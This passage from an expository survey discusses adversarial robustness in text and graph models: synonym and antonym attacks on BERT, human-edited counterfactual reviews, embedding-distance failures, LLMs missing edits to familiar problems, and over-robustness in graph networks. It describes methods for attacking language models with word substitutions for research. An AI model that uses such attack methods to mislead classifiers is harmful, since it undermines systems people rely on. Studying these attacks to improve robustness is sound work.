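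Of the substitutes for the oracle discussed here, only human labels don't depend on a network or on distances between training images. They are practical on MNIST because the invariance attack doesn't depend on the model, so its images need labeling only once. Training on label-changing CIFAR-10 images like those of Bartoldson and colleagues would require new human labels as the network changes.

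## Does the same mismatch arise for text and graphs?

The same mismatch arises for text and graphs, and it is more severe because they are discrete. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, and a link is either present or absent, just as a word either changes or stays. The designers of an image benchmark can shrink the radius until hardly any picture in the ball changes class, but the smallest possible change to a text's wording is one word, which can be enough to reverse the label. In a French legal text, replacing "doit" ("must") with "peut" ("may") turns a duty into an option. *LexFlip* (2026) uses such edits to test automatic measures of whether two texts mean the same thing.

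But a full paraphrase can change nearly every word without changing the label. If distance is the number of changed words, any radius that allows the paraphrase also allows a one-word change that reverses the label.

### Which changes do text perturbation sets allow?

Researchers usually limit the number of edited words, permit only synonyms, or both. For synonym swaps, each word gets a list of permitted replacements, and the perturbation set contains every sentence these replacements can produce. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) took its lists from word vectors, which represent each word by numbers computed from the contexts where it appears. A replacement had to be among the word's nearest neighbours and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to it, where 1 means the two vectors point the same way. The attacker could replace every word in the sentence.

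Whether two words are synonyms depends on the sentence. If the list of synonyms for "race" includes "competition", the swap keeps "The runners finished the race" true but makes "The human race began in Africa" false. Chen and colleagues mention a similar swap, though they also cite human studies in which synonym attacks usually preserved the label. In tests of *perturber* (2026), a tool designed to rewrite text without changing its meaning, a language model rated 74% of word-level edits as preserving meaning, compared with 100% of formatting changes. Some of the other 26% may still have preserved the label, since a text's meaning can change slightly without changing its class.

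Synonym sets are also too small. "Nobody under 18 may enter" and "Admission is for adults only" state the same rule, but replacing individual words with synonyms can't turn one into the other.

### Fickle and obstinate models

Chen and colleagues call sensitivity adversarial examples "fickle", because the model changes its answer too easily, and invariance adversarial examples "obstinate". They made fickle examples by replacing words with synonyms, and obstinate ones by replacing a single word with an antonym from WordNet, a dictionary database. An obstinate example therefore differs from the original by only one word, while a fickle one can differ in every word.

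They chose two tasks in which an antonym is likely to change the label. In natural language inference, a model reads two texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In paraphrase identification, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, correctly matched "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" with a similar question. Changing "digital" to "digitized" made it answer that the questions differed. When "difference" was changed to "sameness" instead, it still answered that they matched, with 97.6% confidence.

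Chen and colleagues then trained models with SAFER, a certified method that randomly swaps words for listed synonyms during training. The table gives results for BERT. An attack succeeds if it causes the intended kind of error. A2T is a more conventional form of adversarial training, and BAT is Chen and colleagues' proposed remedy.

| Training | Inference: accuracy | Inference: synonym attack succeeds | Inference: antonym attack succeeds | Paraphrase: synonym attack succeeds | Paraphrase: antonym attack succeeds |
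|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| BAT (triplet version) | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

On both tasks, SAFER made synonym attacks much less successful but antonym attacks more successful. This problem was hard to detect from ordinary accuracy. For RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, the antonym attack's success rate on the inference task rose from 56% to 67%.

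The side effect does not always occur. A2T gave less protection against synonyms, but with it antonym attacks succeeded about as often as before on the inference task and less often on the paraphrase task. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negations instead of swapping antonyms, SAFER made the paraphrase model worse but had no clear effect on the inference model.

It is also unclear why SAFER has this effect. Antonyms often appear in similar contexts, so the synonym lists may have included some, in which case training directly taught the model wrong labels. If the lists contained few antonyms, the model's insensitivity to synonym swaps must have spread to words outside the perturbation set. Training at small radii on MNIST likewise increased invariance errors beyond the training ball.

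Nobody checked the label of each antonym example, so some of the recorded errors may be correct answers. For example, Chen and colleagues change "the weather is great, we should go out" to "the weather is bad, we should go out". Both versions imply an outdoor activity, so the correct label stays the same. The absolute success rates are therefore less reliable than the differences between training methods.

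### Training on synonyms and antonyms together

Balanced adversarial training (BAT) adds a second loss to ordinary training. For each text x, it generates a synonym version x_f and an antonym version x_o, and compares their internal representations in the model. The triplet version of the loss is

$$\max\{0,\; d(x, x_f) + m - d(x, x_o)\},$$

where d is a distance between representations and m is a margin. If the synonym version is at distance 0.2, the antonym version is at 0.3 and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.9. Training can lower it by pulling the synonym version closer or pushing the antonym version away.

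A margin near 1 worked best. Since d runs from 0 to 1, a margin of 1 means the loss reaches zero only when synonym versions are at distance 0 and antonym versions are at distance 1. A perfect classifier would give these same distances, and here WordNet takes its place. Image researchers have no similar dictionary of label-changing edits.

BAT reduced the success of both attacks compared with ordinary training, without lowering BERT's accuracy. But synonym attacks still succeeded more than twice as often against BAT as against SAFER. The antonym test used the same kind of swap as the training, so it doesn't show that the model would detect other changes of meaning.

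### Label-changing edits written by people

People can make a wider range of small edits than dictionary-based substitution allows. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to reverse the verdicts of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic".

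If a model classifies an original review correctly but its edited version incorrectly, the edited review is an invariance adversarial example for that model. The table compares models trained on 3,400 original reviews with models trained on 1,700 original and 1,700 edited reviews.

| Model | Trained on originals: original reviews | Trained on originals: edited reviews | Trained on both: original reviews | Trained on both: edited reviews |
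|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on word counts | 85.1% | 54.3% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Bi-LSTM (a small neural network) | 80.4% | 59.6% | 81.5% | 92.0% |
| BERT | 90.2% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The first two models did little better than guessing on edited reviews until they had trained on some. The linear classifier had learned to associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. These words resemble overly robust features. The editors left them in place when they reversed the verdict, so each word appeared in both a positive and a negative version of the same review and stopped predicting the label.

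More unedited training data was a poor substitute for edited examples. On natural language inference, BERT trained on 500,000 original pairs reached 90.4% accuracy on unedited pairs, but only 54.3% on pairs whose first text workers had edited. Training on 8,300 pairs that included edited ones raised accuracy on the edited pairs to 64.6%.

Part of the improvement could come from learning the editors' style, since BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. But on Amazon product reviews, which nobody had edited, the Bi-LSTM trained on both kinds reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for the one trained only on originals. BERT gained five percentage points on the same test.

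Human edits can mislead a model too. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that a label often depends on several features, and editors may change only some of them. If editors always replace adjectives but leave sarcasm unchanged, sarcasm appears equally often with both labels, and the model learns to ignore it as it does the word "horror". Editing was also slow, at about five minutes per review, and Kaushik and colleagues spent more than $10,000 on both datasets.

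### Can a learned distance between texts tell the edits apart?

Text embeddings are the closest equivalent of LPIPS. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists measures how alike the texts are. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, give a clear case of distance-oracle misalignment. They compared a competition problem with an equivalent version that used different variable names, and with a copy that reversed one inequality and was therefore a different problem. The similarity to the original was 0.821 for the equivalent version and 0.860 for the altered copy.

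The problems come from a test set that Wen, Zainal and colleagues built in *MathNet* (2026) to separate wording from mathematical content. For each of 500 problems, Rashid and Kellis searched a collection of 117,088 problems for an equivalent version in heavily changed wording. Neither of their two embedding models ranked the equivalent version first for any of the 500.

This failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary text. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* that the test's design guarantees the failure rate, because each search includes slightly edited copies that any measure based on wording will prefer. On problems that different countries had printed in different languages, an embedding model without special training ranked the right match first 84.7% of the time. However, that test contained no slightly edited copies, which an attacker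 would supply.

Habibullah and colleagues tested a remedy similar to BAT. They trained one embedding model on reworded problems and another that also had to push slightly altered problems away. The second model ranked the right answer first in 10.3% of the hardest searches, compared with none for the first model, but scored 15.8 points lower on the problems printed in two languages.

Embeddings also lack information about the task. Calling bacon a vegetable changes the meaning of a question a lot, but the change matters only if the answer depends on what bacon is. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) had a person rate how strongly each of 96 edited questions should shift the answer. Embedding distance was almost uncorrelated with these ratings (−0.10). Ratings from a language model that saw the question,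 the original reasoning and the rating criteria correlated with the person's at 0.89.

Such a judge could check far more edits than people can, but its mistakes become label errors. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) therefore tests judges with rewrites that should reverse their verdict and rewordings that should leave it unchanged.

### Do larger language models make both kinds of error?

A model tested only on rewordings can do well by ignoring the text. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids this by using two measures to test models that score how well a caption fits a picture. The first is how much the score changes when the caption is reworded. The second is how often the correct caption scores higher than one with a wrong object, colour or number.

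Le and colleagues ran a similar paired test on four small language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When an edit to a question clearly supported a different answer, the models usually changed theirs. But they were also too sensitive, often changing their answers in more than 20% of cases where the edit should have made no difference.

Stronger models can be too insensitive to changes in familiar problems. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave leading 2025 models 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and ran the resulting code on each problem's original tests. When they repeatedly deleted a tenth of the remaining text, the code still passed 85% of the time. They also reversed key words, such as changing "max" to "min". Correct code for the changed problems should have failed the original tests, but the models' code passed 46% of the time.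 Versions of the models that reason at length before answering did no better.

The 46% probably overstates how often the models missed the change, because the prompts still contained the original function name, which could contradict the edited text. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the name with a neutral one, the figure fell to 34%. The other 54% is also an unreliable measure of success, because code that is wrong for both versions can fail the original tests too. Deletion can also remove information that the task needs.

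Other studies found the same behavior in mathematics. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), small changes to elementary problems lowered models' scores by more than 45% on average, even when the prompt included a statement that the text contained no mistakes. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculated the new answer, −1, but then replaced it with the original problem's answer, 20, on the grounds that a number of feet could not be negative. Models returned to the original answer more often on older test sets, which are more likely to be in their training data.

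Memory of familiar problems is therefore a likely cause, and none of these studies shows that robustness training produced the errors. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to showing this. Researchers trained a medical image model only to answer rewordings of a question consistently. It learned to answer "Yes" to every question about every image, and its accuracy fell to chance. The rewordings preserved the label, so the perturbation set was not too large. The objective did not reward correct answers, and adding a term for accuracy prevented the collapse.

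### Graphs whose true labels can be computed

In many graph tasks, a model classifies nodes, such as scientific papers joined by citations. A graph neural network combines each node's own features, such as the words in a paper, with those of its neighbours. The usual perturbation set lets an attacker add or remove up to a fixed number of links, an L0 limit. People can't easily tell by looking at an altered network whether a node's class has changed, as they can with an altered image of a digit.

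*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by generating graphs from known probabilities. Each of 1,000 nodes gets class A or B by a coin flip. Its features are random numbers centred on a point that depends on its class. Two nodes of the same class are linked with probability p = 0.63%, and two nodes of different classes with probability q = 0.15%, so a typical node has about four links.

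Since all the probabilities are known, Bayes' rule gives the most likely class of a new node, which serves as its true label. For classes of equal size, the rule is approximately

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx (n_A - n_B)\log\frac{p}{q} + K t .$$

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of neighbours in classes A and B, K is the distance between the class centres, and t is the node's position between them, measured from the midpoint towards A. K and t are in units of the features' standard deviation. The node belongs to A if the total is positive.

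Each neighbour contributes log(0.63/0.15), or about 1.4. Suppose K is 1 and a node with average class A features has three A neighbours and one B neighbour. Its features contribute 0.5, so the total is about 3.4. Two new links to class B lower the total to 0.5, and a third makes it negative, so three changes are enough to change the label of a node with four links. Nodes with few links are also common in real networks, and an attacker who can change a handful of links can replace such a node's whole neighbourhood.

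The next table shows how often this happens. When K is small, the features say little and the links matter most.

| | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy, features only | 50.8% | 68.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Best possible accuracy, features and links | 89.7% | 91.7% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Label changes after 1 added link | 14.3% | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Label changes after 3 added links | 58.5% | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
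| Label changes after adding as many links as the node had | 75.7% | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Label changes after adding two more than that | 100% | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

Researchers had used budgets as large as the last of these. Limits on the whole graph have the same problem. A budget of 5% on Cora, a citation network with 5,278 links, allows 263 changes, and an attacker could make many of them at one node. Requiring every node to keep the same number of links doesn't help either, because an attacker can swap endpoints between pairs of links until the whole graph has changed.

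### How much measured robustness is over-robustness?

Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust if it keeps its answer after the true label has changed. In the example above, a model that still answers "A" after four added links appears to withstand four changes, but only the first two preserved the label. Half of its measured robustness is over-robustness. To get a figure for a whole model, they divide the number of changes it withstands by each node's number of links, average over the nodes, and calculate

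$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{\text{robustness while the true label stays the same}}{\text{all measured robustness}} .$$

For a graph convolutional network, a standard type of graph model, the share was 30.3% at K = 0.5 when the attacker could change as many links as the node had. The share was also substantial for the other graph networks whenever the links mattered.

The labels are exact, but the share depends on the attack. The 30.3% comes from a deliberately weak attack, which links the node to the members of the other class with the most similar features. Each new link counts equally towards the true label, but a link to a similar node is less likely to change the network's prediction. With Nettack, a stronger attack that looks for changes the network is sensitive to, the share fell to 11.4%. The same perturbation sets therefore contain both kinds of error, and the choice of attack determines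 which kind a test mostly finds. Correcting for over-robustness could change the ranking of the models considerably under weak attacks, but left it unchanged under strong ones.

### Using the neighbours' labels

The graph networks in this study use the neighbours' features but not their known labels, although the formula for the true class depends on those labels. Label propagation adds the labels by starting with the known ones and the network's predictions for the other nodes, then repeatedly mixing each node's values with those of its neighbours. A new link to a class B node therefore brings in that node's label and shifts the prediction towards B.

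Adding label propagation to the graph convolutional network reduced its over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy on unaltered graphs. It also often improved robustness to changes that preserve the label. This is unusual among remedies for overlarge perturbation sets, because it does not trade one kind of robustness for the other. Label propagation works because it gives the model information that defines the class in these graphs.

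The evidence from real networks is weaker. On Cora-ML, another citation network, a typical paper with a single link kept its predicted class after more than ten added links. Gosch and colleagues suspect that much of this is over-robustness, but they had no true labels to check this against.

However, the computed label may not be the true one. Adding false citations to a physics paper does not turn it into a biology paper. The computed label is the best guess for someone who sees the altered graph and assumes that all its links are genuine, so a model that ignores the false links may be right about the paper. The definition fits better when the links are part of what the label describes. For example, if someone takes over a social media account and starts to behave differently, the account's new connections are real evidence that its class has changed.
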